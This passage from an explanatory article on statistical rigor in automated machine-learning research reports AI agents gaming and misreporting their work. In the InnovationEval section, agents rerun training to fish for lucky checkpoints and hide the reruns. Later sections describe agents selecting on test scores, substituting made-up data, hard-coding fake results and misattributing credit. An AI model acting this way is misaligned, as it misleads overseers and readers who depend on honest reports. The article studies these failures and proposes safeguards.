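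The best number of candidates to start with depends on how noisy the runs are and how much the candidates differ, which the researcher seldom knows in advance. The *Hyperband* algorithm therefore tries several starting numbers. With a maximum of 81 units of training budget per candidate, these range from 81 candidates with one unit each to five candidates with 81 units each.

If the researcher does know these quantities, just two rounds can beat an even split. In the 1,000-run example, the best even split was about 100 candidates with ten runs each, and its winner had a true gain of 0.0011. Screening 500 candidates once and then giving ten fresh runs to each of the best 50 also takes 1,000 runs, and the winner's true gain is about 0.0012. The improvement is modest because a single run gives little information about any candidate in this example, so the first round often drops good ones.

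### What to change in a confirmation

A confirmation run can differ from the screening run in several ways, and each tests a different explanation for the gain.

| What changes | What the gain probably depended on if it disappears |
|---|---|
| Random seeds | Luck in one training run |
| Evaluation text or questions | The particular items in the selection set |
| Training data | The documents used in the search |
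| The code, written again from the same idea | One well-written program |
| Model size or length of training | The small scale of the screening runs |
| Benchmark | One way of measuring the ability |

It makes sense to test new seeds first, because luck is the most common explanation for an apparent gain and the test takes little compute. If a researcher changes the seed, the scale and everything else at once, a gain that survives is strong evidence for the training change, but if the gain disappears, nobody can tell whether the original result was a fluke or the change doesn't work at the new scale.

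### A second seed in the loop

Agents can run confirmations during the search, before a lucky change becomes the basis for later ones. *AutoScientists* calls this problem "champion pollution" and describes a rule to prevent it. If a candidate beats the incumbent by more than 2σ, where σ is the standard deviation across runs of the same code, the agents accept it at once. If it wins by less, they train it with a second seed and accept it only if that run also beats the incumbent.

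The agents estimate σ from these repeated runs, so they spend no extra compute on it. After three pairs of runs of the same code, they compute

σ = √(Σ d² / 2n)

where d is the difference between the two runs in a pair and n is the number of pairs. They fix the value after five pairs. Five pairs give only a rough estimate, and the true σ could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.5 times as large.

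If the incumbent's score is exact, this rule still accepts 26% of useless changes, compared with 50% under keep-if-better. About 2% pass outright by leading by more than 2σ. Another 48% lead by less than that and get a second run, and half of those come out ahead again. A change with a true gain of one σ passes 73% of the time. The second seed roughly halves the number of false acceptances for little extra compute, but a lab should still confirm the final recipe separately.

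*AutoScientists* later reran five configurations with new seeds and estimated σ at about 0.0007 bits per byte. The 0.0005 gain from a shorter attention window was therefore smaller than the noise in one run.

In one experiment, the agents started from a recipe that 50 earlier trials had improved. They accepted seven of 93 changes and lowered the score from 0.9777 to 0.9730. One of the seven only recalibrated the starting recipe's score for noise. The luckiest of 93 runs of an unchanged recipe would typically score about 0.0017 better than average, so luck in a single run is too small to explain the whole drop of 0.0047.

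### Taking a stack of changes apart

After a long search, a recipe may contain 20 accepted changes. A leave-one-out test checks which of them matter by removing one change at a time, keeping the rest, and measuring how much performance falls.

Jain and Linares (2026), in *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy*, used this test on recipes for training networks to steer a simulated spacecraft. In their first task, the network had to bring the spacecraft to a target and was scored on its average final distance from it. The untuned recipe missed by 4.04 meters, with a standard deviation of 0.26 over ten seeds. After 57 experiments, the agent's recipe missed by 0.094 meters in its best run.

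Before testing individual changes, Jain and Linares reran the leading recipes with ten fresh seeds. A narrower network was more reliable than the one with the best single score, missing by 0.101 meters on average. The reruns made a larger difference on their second task, docking around a forbidden zone. The recipe with the best single score, 0.33 (lower is better), averaged 0.61 over ten new seeds, while a wider network averaged 0.38. Picking the better of two averages adds some bias, but it is negligible with ten seeds each and a gap this wide.

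Jain and Linares then removed the nine changes in the first recipe one at a time. Five clearly mattered, including the amount of training data and the learning rate. The other four, including the batch size and the activation function, seemed to have no effect. But removing all four together raised the average miss from 0.101 to 0.192 meters, so Jain and Linares kept them.

Such a result can arise when two changes solve the same problem, so that removing either one does no harm while the other remains. The test was also rather coarse, because it measured each effect against the 0.26-meter noise of the untuned recipe, while the tuned recipe varied by only 0.007 meters. Removing a change could double the miss and still count as having no effect, so some of the four may have mattered individually.

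The docking recipe was easier to simplify. A version with only two of the agent's changes, more training data and longer training, still met the target and never entered the forbidden zone. Jain and Linares also tested this version with new seeds. This retest is necessary because dropping changes that look useless is another selection based on noisy scores.

Leave-one-out tests need a lot of compute when each change has a small effect. For 20 changes, the researcher trains 21 recipes, the full one and 20 that each leave out one change. By the earlier sample-size formula, detecting effects of one σ takes 16 runs of each recipe, or 336 in total. At five minutes a run, that is 28 hours on one GPU. Detecting effects half as large takes more than four days.

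### Reporting the whole procedure

Sometimes a team wants to evaluate its tuning method rather than a single winner. It then needs to estimate how well the result would perform on average if the team ran the same search again on new data and deployed whatever came out. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes SIREN, a way to report this average for searches over prompts and programs.

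The team first finishes the search and freezes a shortlist of candidates. It then takes evaluation questions that the search never used and repeats the following steps, ten times in the main experiments:

1. Split the questions at random into two halves.
2. Score every candidate on one half and give higher-scoring candidates more weight.
3. Score the candidates on the other half and take their weighted average.

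The reported score is the average over all the splits. Its confidence interval comes from a bootstrap that reweights the questions, so the interval accounts for the effect of the scores on the weights.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on math and law questions with 11 open-weight models, two tuning programs and four search budgets, for a total of 176 combinations. The best candidate's score on the evaluation questions averaged 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference value, depending on the subject and the tuning program. SIREN stayed within 0.2 points of the reference. On whether the tuned system was better than the default, the best candidate's score led to the same conclusion as the reference in 109 of the 176 combinations, and SIREN did in 167.

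Part of this advantage comes from the choice of reference, which uses the same weights as SIREN. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison mixes estimation errors with differences between reporting rules. The weights are also nearly equal. With the setting they used, a candidate with 40% accuracy gets a weight of 52.5% and a rival with 30% gets 47.5%. The reported score is therefore close to the average of the shortlist, and a team that deploys only its best candidate should expect to do somewhat better than that score.

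The confidence intervals also treat the search as fixed, so they don't show how much the result would vary if the team searched again. If the search compares training recipes, the team would also have to retrain the shortlisted ones, because splitting the questions doesn't remove the effect of luck in training.

### Several layers of checks

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner), published by Anthropic in August 2026, is the fullest example of layered confirmation. In this study, AI agents proposed 1,601 training methods to reduce ten kinds of bad behavior in small language models. These behaviors included deception, flattery, and obeying malicious instructions hidden in a document (prompt injection).

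For each behavior, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each method trained a model with 2 to 7 billion parameters for about half an hour on one GPU. A separate program then scored the model on three to five benchmarks whose questions the agents never saw. Each benchmark score was the share of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect one that training closed. The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, which falls to zero if any benchmark fails to improve, so a method couldn't win by doing well on just one.

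The next check was a held-out benchmark that the agents didn't know about. The top method beat the untrained model on it for all ten behaviors. If the methods had no effect, ten out of ten would happen by chance about once in 1,000 tries.

Chen and colleagues then used the held-out benchmark to decide which of the leading methods to study further. That made the benchmark a selection set, as they point out, so they needed another test that they had not used to choose methods. They used Petri, an automated audit in which a language model invents new scenarios, talks with the trained model over several turns and scores its worst behavior. Models trained with the chosen methods did better than the untrained model on nearly every behavior and conversation length. The methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

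The agents' methods scored higher than ideas from 28 experienced researchers, but Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. The researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' figure was also the best of roughly 150 scores, so it was "biased upwards by taking a maximum over noisy evaluations". The best human idea for each behavior was chosen from at most seven, each run with three training seeds.

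Another experiment shows why the agents needed several benchmarks. Chen and colleagues had a team of agents work on prompt injection using only one benchmark, then retrained the winning method and tested it more widely. It closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark, but only 2.0% on a second, and it widened the gap by 11.9% on a third. The 70.9% came from a retrained model, so a lucky training run can't explain it.

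The same method closed 69.4% of the gap on the held-out benchmark. If Chen and colleagues had checked only that benchmark, they would have concluded that the method generalized well. They repeated the experiment with three teams working against jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Each team improved its own benchmark, but its winning method changed the average score on three others by no more than 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1.

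The audits also suggest that the top methods on the leaderboard are closer to those in the middle than their ranks imply. On deception, where lower audit scores are better, the untrained model scored 7.5, a method from the middle of the leaderboard 5.4 and the winner 5.7. On prompt injection, they scored 8.7, 2.5 and 2.1. Chen and colleagues suggest that there may be nothing more to learn from the benchmarks, that the small models may have reached their limit, or that gains continue too slowly to detect. Luck in the top scores would produce the same pattern.

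The check on general ability was the weakest layer. It rejected a method only if the loss was statistically significant, which with a few hundred questions per test required a drop of roughly 11 to 13 points. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten chosen methods, by 9.5 to 12.0 points for five of them, but all ten passed. Drops in all ten are unlikely to be chance, so passing this check does not mean a method is harmless.

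In a later experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tested over 50 sets of training data on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The best set closed 65% of the safety gap in the Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released model. Sonnet 5 was trying to improve the audit score itself, so the 65% is a score on the selection set and probably somewhat too high.

### Tuned baselines and larger models

A gain can replicate with any number of new seeds and still be misleading if the incumbent was poorly tuned. Xin (2026), in *Tune the Baseline First*, studied a change to Muon, a recent optimizer, that reduces weight decay as training goes on. Weight decay shrinks a network's weights slightly at each update. With the same settings for both versions, the change improved a small language model by 0.035 bits per byte. Seed noise was about 0.001, so more seeds would only have confirmed the gain.

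Xin then tuned the learning rate and weight decay separately for each version, and the gain fell to 0.0026, with a 95% interval from 0.0018 to 0.0034. The saving in compute shrank from a factor of 1.52 to 1.03. The shared settings had applied too much weight decay, which hurt the old version more. Lowering it recovered most of the difference. The remaining gain held with all four seeds Xin tried.

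Wen and colleagues found the same problem in published claims that new optimizers train language models up to twice as fast as AdamW, the standard choice. On a model with about 100 million parameters, they doubled AdamW's speed by changing only the learning rate in a widely used recipe. After they tuned all the optimizers carefully, none was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. In *Optimizers for Diffusion Models* (2026), no alternative beat an equally well-tuned AdamW on one text task or on a set of face images, though two clearly beat it on another text task.

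Automated loops can easily overstate a gain by tuning the new method more than the incumbent. If an agent tries a new optimizer at ten learning rates and compares the best result with an incumbent run at only one, part of the gain comes from the extra tuning and part from picking the luckiest of ten runs. Giving the incumbent the same ten trials makes the comparison fairer on both counts.

Gains can also change with model size. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, the speedup from the best optimizers fell from 1.4 times at 0.1 billion parameters to 1.1 times at 1.2 billion. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) reports almost the same ranking of optimizers at 124 million and 210 million parameters, but that is less than a doubling in size, and a ranking can stay the same while the gains shrink.

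Xin's tuned gain grew instead, from 0.0036 to 0.0051 bits per byte, as the parameters active for each token rose from 1.9 million to 15 million. This trend is less certain than the result for the smallest model because it rests on three sizes, the two larger ones had a single seed per setting, and some of the best settings lay outside the range that Xin tried. But it shows that a lab can't assume every small gain will vanish in a larger model.

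### When confirmation costs more than the search

Confirming each change at the model size the lab cares about often takes too much compute. Training compute grows roughly with the number of parameters times the amount of text, so if the text grows in proportion to the model, a model ten times as large takes about 100 times as much compute.

Xin planned a fourth model size, with 51 million active parameters, but didn't run it because it would have taken too much compute. At the speeds Xin measured on a single older GPU, one run of the smallest model takes about half an hour, while one run of the planned model would take 16 days. That is as long as about 750 runs of the smallest model, and the whole study had 81 runs.

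The same problem arises with Karpathy's results. At five minutes each, 700 screening runs take about 58 GPU-hours. One run of the larger model takes 1.80 hours on eight GPUs, or 14.4 GPU-hours. Detecting a gain of one σ in that model would take about 460 GPU-hours with 16 runs of each of two recipes, eight times as much as the search. A leave-one-out test of 20 changes would take about 4,800 GPU-hours. If scores vary less between runs of the larger model, fewer runs will be enough, but measuring that variation also requires repeated runs.

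Labs can instead measure a change at several small sizes and extrapolate, but the extrapolation adds its own error. Xin used the two smallest models to predict the best combination of learning rate and weight decay for the third. The predictions were 1.3 to 1.5 times too high, and using them would have raised the loss by 0.0014 bits per byte for one version and 0.0020 for the other. These errors are a large fraction of the 0.0051 gain that the comparison was meant to measure.

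It takes less compute to confirm individual changes in the small model, remove those that do nothing, and test the rest together in the large one. One large run with the changes and one without would take about 29 GPU-hours, half as much as the search. Two runs can detect only a total gain several times the noise, but 20 small improvements may well add up to that.

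## Agents that rerun until lucky or report only their best result

Confirmation runs correct an overstated gain only if the agent averages them and reports them all. If it keeps the best one and drops the rest, the extra runs make the overstatement worse.

The winner's curse affects honest agents too. An agent that tests 700 different edits, logs every score and keeps the best will overstate its gain, but anyone with the log can estimate by how much. The *AI R&D Evaluation Report* from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, discloses such selection by giving both the best score from k attempts at a research task and the value of k. An agent adds to the bias when it repeats a run to get a good score, decides afterwards which checkpoint or metric counts, or leaves failed trials out of its write-up.

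### Rerunning an unchanged recipe

Suppose an agent trains the same recipe m times and reports the best score. By the selection model, that score is better than the recipe's true average by, on average:

κ_m × σ

As before, κ_m is the average of the largest of m draws from a standard bell curve. The table uses σ = 0.0007 bits per byte, the estimate from *AutoScientists*.

| Runs of the same recipe | κ_m | Apparent gain, in thousandths of a bit per byte |
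|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.1 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.8 |

Picking the best of ten runs of an unchanged recipe produces an apparent gain as large as the 0.0011 drop in score from the optimizer change accepted in *AutoScientists*. The 0.0090 gain from halving the batch size is about 13 standard deviations, too large for any realistic number of reruns to produce. Rerunning for luck is therefore mainly a problem for small gains, which make up most of what an agent finds in a well-tuned recipe.

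Rerunning one recipe ten times raises the best score by as much as testing ten different useless edits once each. But when an agent tests ten different edits, some might help, so part of the winner's lead could be real. Reruns of one recipe have no true differences between them, so in the selection model s and the reliability are both zero, and the whole lead is luck.

The runs themselves are useful, because their average has no selection bias and their scatter provides the estimate of σ that Karpathy's loop lacks.

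An agent that chooses its checkpoint after seeing the scores selects the highest score a second time. Heineman and colleagues found a 1.7-point range between checkpoints on ARC Challenge. With that range, reporting the best checkpoint would add roughly half of it, or 0.85 points, to the average checkpoint's score.

Choosing which metric to report inflates the result in the same way. If five metrics are equally noisy and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, reporting the most flattering one adds κ_5 × √(1 − 0.5) × σ, or about 0.8σ.

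When an agent leaves out failed trials, readers can't correct for the winner's curse because they don't know how many chances the agent had to get a good score.

### Fishing for checkpoints in InnovationEval

Two leading models did this in InnovationEval, a test by the research group Epoch AI. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) describes the test's first results. An agent has to invent a post-training method, a way of training a language model further after its initial training on text, that beats a strong existing baseline. Epoch compares the gain with that of a recent human invention the agent has never seen. For the first results, this was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

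Epoch gave two agents, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 3,000 GPU-hours each and no internet access. The agents had to come up with ideas, implement them, analyze the results and keep revising until they succeeded or gave up, but neither came close to SDPO.

When Fable 5 and Sol struggled to make progress, both reran nearly identical training runs, which gave a useless method more chances to score well. Their transcripts show that both recognized this would falsely inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". In its write-up, it mentioned them only in passing and only for some metrics, while Sol left its reruns out.

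Fable 5's method brought no improvement, so the gain it claimed was noise. Sol's method brought a small improvement, apparently by copying earlier methods that Sol had access to. On a generous assessment, it achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores at similar training times and excluded the gains from reruns, the figure fell to 15%. Because that figure combines the two corrections, it doesn't show how much the reruns alone had added.

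Both write-ups also gave credit to the wrong things. They described their new mechanisms in detail, although those mechanisms did little, and barely mentioned the earlier work behind them. A later model, Fable 5.1, presented one change as its main innovation even though that change contributed little to its score. Checking such a claim takes a leave-one-out test, because fresh seeds can show whether the total gain is real but not which change produced it.

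The evidence comes from a single task, so it doesn't show how often agents behave this way. But the two agents came from different companies, and both did it when honest attempts weren't working.

### Choosing by test scores

An agent can also select on test scores because of how its developers built it. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) looked for this in Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source programs that carry out research projects and write papers about them. In both, a language model judges the completed experiments and picks one to develop or report.

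The researchers invented a task that the models couldn't have seen in training, in which a program has to work out a hidden rule for accepting or rejecting sequences of colored shapes. From each of 20 projects per system, they took five experiments that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test scores. They then reversed the order of the test scores, so that the best experiment by training and validation now had the worst test score. Each system chose from the original and altered sets 200 times.

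| Experiment chosen | Agent Laboratory, original | Agent Laboratory, reversed | AI Scientist v2, original | AI Scientist v2, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best by training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst by training and validation | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

The test scores clearly influenced both systems, since nothing else had changed, and they influenced The AI Scientist v2 much more strongly. Avoiding an experiment because of a terrible test score uses the test set for selection, so the winner's reported score will tend to be too high. Avoiding it isn't always a mistake, though, since the score may reveal a real fault.

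The experiment doesn't measure the size of that overstatement, which may be small. On 10,000 test items, the highest-scoring of five equally good classifiers with a true accuracy of 70% would score only about half a percentage point too high.

Undisclosed changes to the data distorted results far more. In another experiment, Luo and colleagues randomly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels, so even a program that had learned the rule perfectly should have scored only about 80% or 70%. In five of its 20 runs, The AI Scientist v2 replaced the full benchmark with a subset or with data it had made up. Three of those runs reported 100% accuracy, and the papers it wrote didn't always disclose the substitution.

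### Papers that don't match their experiments

Comparing a paper with its code, logs and result files can catch some unsupported results. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), two of the researchers did this for 117 papers written by AI agents in a setup called ResearchArena. Three agents chose their own questions within 13 areas of computer science, ran experiments and wrote up the results.

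| Agent | Paper contradicts its code or results | Experiments depart from the plan | Too little evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 5% | 21% | 41% |
| Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | 31% | 18% | 26% |
| Kimi Code (K2.5) | 77% | 33% | 82% |

One of Claude Code's papers reported a study of 87 benchmark programs, but its files supported only 20. Other papers left out comparisons that the agent had planned, or used a single seed for comparisons that needed several.

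In one Kimi Code paper, the agent had hard-coded the results and added random variation to produce the separate "runs". A reader who used those runs to estimate seed noise would have measured only the variation the agent added.

Codex had a low rate of contradictions partly because it attempted less. It planned an average of 5.7 experiments per paper, compared with 10.6 for Claude Code and 13.2 for Kimi Code, and often called its studies pilots. The check also compares reported numbers only with the files the agent kept. If an agent runs a recipe ten times and saves only the best result, the paper will match the files. Codex's 5% rate therefore doesn't rule out selective reporting.

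Complete logs help with that. Luo and colleagues had a language model look for four kinds of problem, first from the paper alone and then with the logs and code as well. Its overall accuracy rose from 51%, no better than guessing, to 74%. With the logs and code, it recognized 67% of the cases where a system had selected on test results, up from 32%, but it also wrongly flagged 27% of the projects without that problem. If one project in ten had selected on test results, 78% of the model's warnings would be false alarms, so a warning is a reason to look at the logs but doesn't prove that the problem exists.

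### Deception, confusion or imitation

The best evidence for deception is in the InnovationEval transcripts. Both agents recognized that rerunning would falsely inflate their scores, did it anyway, and didn't fully disclose it. Owen and Bye think this is probably reward hacking, which means raising a score without doing the work it is supposed to measure. They leave open how much it reflects deliberate cheating, real confusion or incoherent behavior. An agent can knowingly inflate its score without intending to mislead readers of its report.

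Confusion explains some of the other behavior better than an attempt to look good does. Luo and colleagues gave the systems two equally valid metrics and added label noise that lowered one more than the other. In all 20 runs where the prompt listed a particular metric first, Agent Laboratory reported only that metric, including the ten where the other metric would have looked better. When it had to choose benchmarks, it usually took the first four on the list.

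In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, agents had six days to answer the questions behind two unpublished conference papers. They completed the engineering but made little progress on the research, and their recurring failures included misjudging what was publishable and drifting from their instructions. An agent that loses track of its instructions might also lose track of which runs it should report, but confusion alone doesn't explain runs that the agent itself described as fishing.

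The agents may also be imitating the human-written papers they were trained on, which seldom list every failed attempt. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) describes how publication turns a branching process into a linear story and leaves out most of what researchers learned. In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) list "bias toward training data defaults" among the failures in their four attempts to automate machine-learning research, which makes imitation plausible. A direct test would be to train a model on complete research records and see whether it reports more of its own failures.

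Imitation probably explains more of the omissions than of the reruns, since Fable 5 and Sol both understood what the reruns would do. To test whether confusion or the reward causes the reruns, an experimenter could explain to an agent why the best score from several identical runs is misleading, while still rewarding the best score. If the agent then averages its runs, it was probably confused before. If it keeps rerunning to get a lucky score, the reward is the more likely cause.

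The best of ten reruns is on average 1.54σ too high whatever the agent intended, but the agent's intent does affect which remedy will work. Clear instructions may be enough for a confused agent, while one that pursues the score needs rules it can't get around.

### Freezing the description before the results

One remedy is to have the agent describe its method before it sees the results that will support its claim. The description should specify the exact code, the training length, the metric, the number of seeds, and a rule for choosing the checkpoint, such as always taking the last one. It should also identify the part the agent thinks produces the gain and specify a comparison without it. A program then stores a copy of the description that the agent can't edit.

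Writing the description before the run takes little extra work in a loop like Karpathy's, because the agent already saves its edit before training and the scoring code already fixes the metric. The description matters more in a project like InnovationEval, where the agent has many ways to choose a favorable checkpoint and a more impressive explanation after the run.

Even with a frozen description, an agent can run 50 trials first and then describe the winner. This is legitimate only if the agent presents those trials as a search and tests the frozen method in new runs.

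### Counting every trial

Readers need to know how many trials came before a reported result. The count shouldn't depend on the agent, which could forget or conceal runs. The program that starts training jobs can number each one and record its code, seed and start time before any score exists. The record then includes crashed and abandoned runs, so the agent can't leave out a run whose early results looked bad.

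Readers can check the number of reported runs against the computing budget. Suppose an agent uses 3,000 GPU-hours and each full run takes 20. That is enough for 150 runs, so a write-up that describes only 12 leaves 2,760 GPU-hours unexplained. If 40 of the logged runs used the same recipe, luck alone would put the best about 2.2σ above their average.

*The Last Human-Written Paper* proposes a fuller record, with executable code, a map of the approaches the researchers tried and abandoned, and a link from each claim to raw outputs. A program collects decisions and dead ends during the work. In tests on two existing benchmarks, the format raised the success rate for reproducing research from 57.4% to 64.4%, and accuracy on questions about it from 72.4% to 93.7%. These results show that the records are useful to later readers, but not whether agents that have to keep them less often rerun experiments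 for a good score or report only their best result.

### Limiting the evaluator

An agent that can score its work any number of times can keep the highest score. Limiting calls to the official evaluator caps how many scores it can choose from. The agent can still use its own validation data freely, as long as the final score comes from data it hasn't used. In systems like the ones Luo and colleagues tested, developers should also hide the test scores from the component that picks the winning experiment.

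Hidden questions and a limit on calls don't stop an agent from training the same recipe 20 times, picking the best checkpoint on its own validation data and submitting only that one. That checkpoint may also do better on the hidden questions, because a lucky training run can produce a better model. The evaluator should therefore accept the recipe's code and retrain the model with seeds that the agent can't choose. The agent then gains no advantage from a lucky checkpoint, but each submission takes at least one full training run.

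### One score per recipe

The simplest way to remove the reward for reruns is to give each distinct recipe a single score, the average of all its runs. Another run then makes the score more precise instead of giving the agent another chance at a high one.

The agent still shouldn't decide when to stop. Suppose it stops after one run if the result is above the recipe's true average, and otherwise runs the recipe once more and reports the average of both. The reported score is then 0.2σ too high on average. That is less than the 0.56σ from taking the better of two runs, but fixing the number of runs in advance and averaging them all removes the bias.

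An agent could also get around the rule with trivial edits. Renaming a variable or lengthening the warmup from 200 steps to 220 creates a technically different recipe with its own score. The near-identical reruns in InnovationEval suggest that agents would do this, so the scoring program should group close variants and shrink their scores toward the group's average.

Doing this loses little. Suppose the true scores of ten close variants have a standard deviation of 0.2σ. The variant with the highest measured score will measure about 1.57σ above the group's average, but its true advantage will be only 0.06σ. If one variant is much better than the others, a few fresh runs of it will show that.

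## Whether automated research at scale fills the record with false positives

Averaging every run of a recipe keeps lucky runs from inflating one agent's scores. But agents at many labs now screen training changes at the same time, and their results go into papers, leaderboards and shared code that other agents build on. This record could fill up with changes that do nothing, or agents could check it more thoroughly than people ever have.

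### The case for expecting it

*Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (2025) opens with an automated system that tests 2,000 hypotheses overnight. At the 5% level, about 100 of them will pass by chance even if none is true. A person who tests 20 ideas a year would take a century to produce that many false positives.

Spreading the work over many agents produces more false positives. A single loop that compares each edit with a stored score accepts only about six of 700 useless edits, because the stored score soon becomes a lucky one that is hard to beat. If 70 agents test ten of those edits each, and each agent starts from its own single run of the incumbent, they accept about 141 in total. Each agent starts with a score that lucky edits have not yet raised, so its first few edits pass easily.

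The share of candidates that truly help also falls as a search uses up the easy gains. Ji and Ding (2026), in *Rehearse*, report that in public logs of automated research, 70% of modifications helped in the first two iterations, but only 43% did from the sixth iteration on. The true decline may be steeper, because if the logs count a change as helpful whenever its score improved, about half of a batch of useless changes would appear to help. Hu and Tang measured the share on held-out items in their prompt-writing loops, and it fell from at least three quarters to between 4% and 39%.

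An accepted change becomes part of the baseline for later ones, and other agents may copy it. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes controlled trials in which agents that could see each other's scores crowded around an early leader instead of exploring. If the leader scored well only by luck, all of them spend their runs on variations of a useless change.

Agents also form their expectations from published papers. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) supposes, as a rough estimate, that papers present 92% of their hypotheses as successful, while only about 36% hold up. An agent with those expectations has little reason to doubt a good score.

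### Ioannidis's formula

John Ioannidis made the best-known version of this argument about medical research. Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, used R for the ratio of true to false hypotheses among those a field tests. The share of positive findings that are true is then:

true share = power × R / (power × R + α)

This is the earlier formula for the false share in another form, since R equals π/(1 − π). A finding is more likely true than false only if power × R is greater than α. For a test at the 5% level that detects half of the real changes, this means that more than one candidate in 11 has to help.

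Ioannidis added a term for bias, u, which is the share of otherwise negative analyses that researchers report as positive. In a training loop, u would cover negative results turned positive by rerunning a change until it gets a lucky score or by picking the checkpoint that makes it look best. To account for bias, the formula uses power + u(1 − power) in place of power and α + u(1 − α) in place of α.

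The table shows the share of accepted changes that truly help as the base rate falls, with 50% power in each test.

| Base rate | One 5% test | One 5% test with 10% bias | Two independent 5% tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 96% | 90% | 99.6% |
| 43% | 88% | 74% | 99% |
| 20% | 71% | 49% | 96% |
| 2% | 17% | 7% | 67% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 2% | 33% |

A loop can therefore keep the same rule and produce mostly true findings in its first week but mostly false ones a month later. A second test with fresh runs offsets much, but not all, of the decline.

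The formula also has a version for several teams testing the same idea. Suppose ten agents each test an idea, the base rate is 2%, and we know only that at least one test passed. The idea then has a 5% chance of working, compared with 17% if a single agent had tested it and it passed, because a useless idea had ten chances to pass.

The same ten tests can settle the question if all the results are public. A formula in *Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens, 2007) gives an idea that passes at least four of the ten a 94% chance of working, and 83% of real improvements would pass that many. Running many trials does harm when failures go unreported, which is why Moonesinghe and colleagues warn that replication has to come with full reporting.

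Goodman and Greenland (2007), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, object that Ioannidis's model gives even very good studies little weight as evidence. Because of the model's bias term, with 10% bias and a base rate of 2%, only 17% of findings would be true even if the test never made a mistake. The model also treats all passes alike, whether a candidate beats the threshold narrowly or by a wide margin. Luck can't explain a gain of 13 standard deviations, like the one from halving the batch size in *AutoScientists*, at any plausible base rate. The model fits the many small gains near the threshold much better.

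Dividing changes into true and false is also crude, because the effects of training changes probably vary continuously. *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?* covers this case. In the earlier example with bell-shaped true gains, the best of 1,000 candidates was an improvement about 95% of the time, although its measured gain was five times too large. If true effects look like that, most winners that enter the record will be real improvements with exaggerated gains.

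### Logging every trial

Software can keep failed runs in the record by logging every run an agent starts. *LoopTitan* (2026), a study of language-model design by people and agents, released 482 run records from 12 experiments over 36 days, including 31 that failed or were stopped. The software created each record before the run got a GPU. For 11 of the 12 experiments, the researchers registered predictions before they saw results. *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* proposes code that cannot test a hypothesis without updating the error budget.

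Agents that have to keep their own records do it badly. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Carnegie Mellon and other institutions, gave nine agents 15 open problems from computational science. Scientists had proposed each problem as a follow-up to one of their own papers and listed what a good answer would need. Each agent had to research and write a paper on every problem. None of the 135 submissions met all the listed requirements.

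In 128 of them, the required files or records were inadequate. The agents had been instructed to provide these, including a plan written before the evaluation runs, a training log for each seed and a list of attempted work. They had no time limit and could reopen their work up to five times.

The number of tests is known only where the lab's software counts them, and the count helps only if someone uses it when judging the results. Karpathy's loop, for example, logs every edit, but it still kept a change of the random seed to 137.

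### Repeating runs, and waiting for a larger one

Replication takes little human labor, because an agent can start confirmation runs by itself. Jain and Linares's spacecraft agent first merges configurations that differ only in their seed, then reruns the best few. The merging step alone would have exposed seed 137.

But a replication takes one run, just as a new trial does, and cheaper agents don't change that. A loop that rewards new records gives its agent a reason to use the run on a new idea instead, so labs will probably have to reserve some compute for replications.

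If a lab promotes a useless change alone, a larger run will expose it by failing to improve, so nobody needs to look for it beforehand. But when the lab promotes a stack of changes together, like Karpathy's 20 edits, a few good changes can hide useless ones, and the lab still has to look for them.

In the NanoGPT speedrun, for example, an AI system called Station found that the compiled code had been silently ignoring a setting for the attention window. Human contributors had missed this for months, even though the recipe averaged more than three new records a month.

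Human researchers also filled the record with weak results long before agents could. *Parameter Golf* (Paudel and Sheshappanavar, 2026) cites a 2021 study in which Sharan Narang and colleagues tested dozens of published modifications to the Transformer, the standard design for language models. Almost none robustly beat the original under matched conditions. Agents could now run such direct comparisons routinely.

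### Parameter Golf

In 2026, the Parameter Golf contest tested several of these safeguards on many agents. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* reports more than 2,000 submissions from over 1,000 participants, the vast majority of whom mentioned using coding agents. Each model had to train within ten minutes on eight H100 GPUs. In 43 days, the best verified score fell from 1.2244 to 1.058 bits per byte.

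A new record had to beat the old one by 0.005 nats at p < 0.01. If 2,000 useless entries each took an ordinary 1% test once, about 20 would pass. More would pass if entrants tested variants privately first, and the contest's rules page, *record submissions*, explicitly allowed tuning over many runs and discouraged only the search for lucky seeds. If 2,000 entrants each privately tested ten useless variants, about 190 of them (9.6%) would have at least one that passed and could submit it. With 100 variants each, about 1,270 would.

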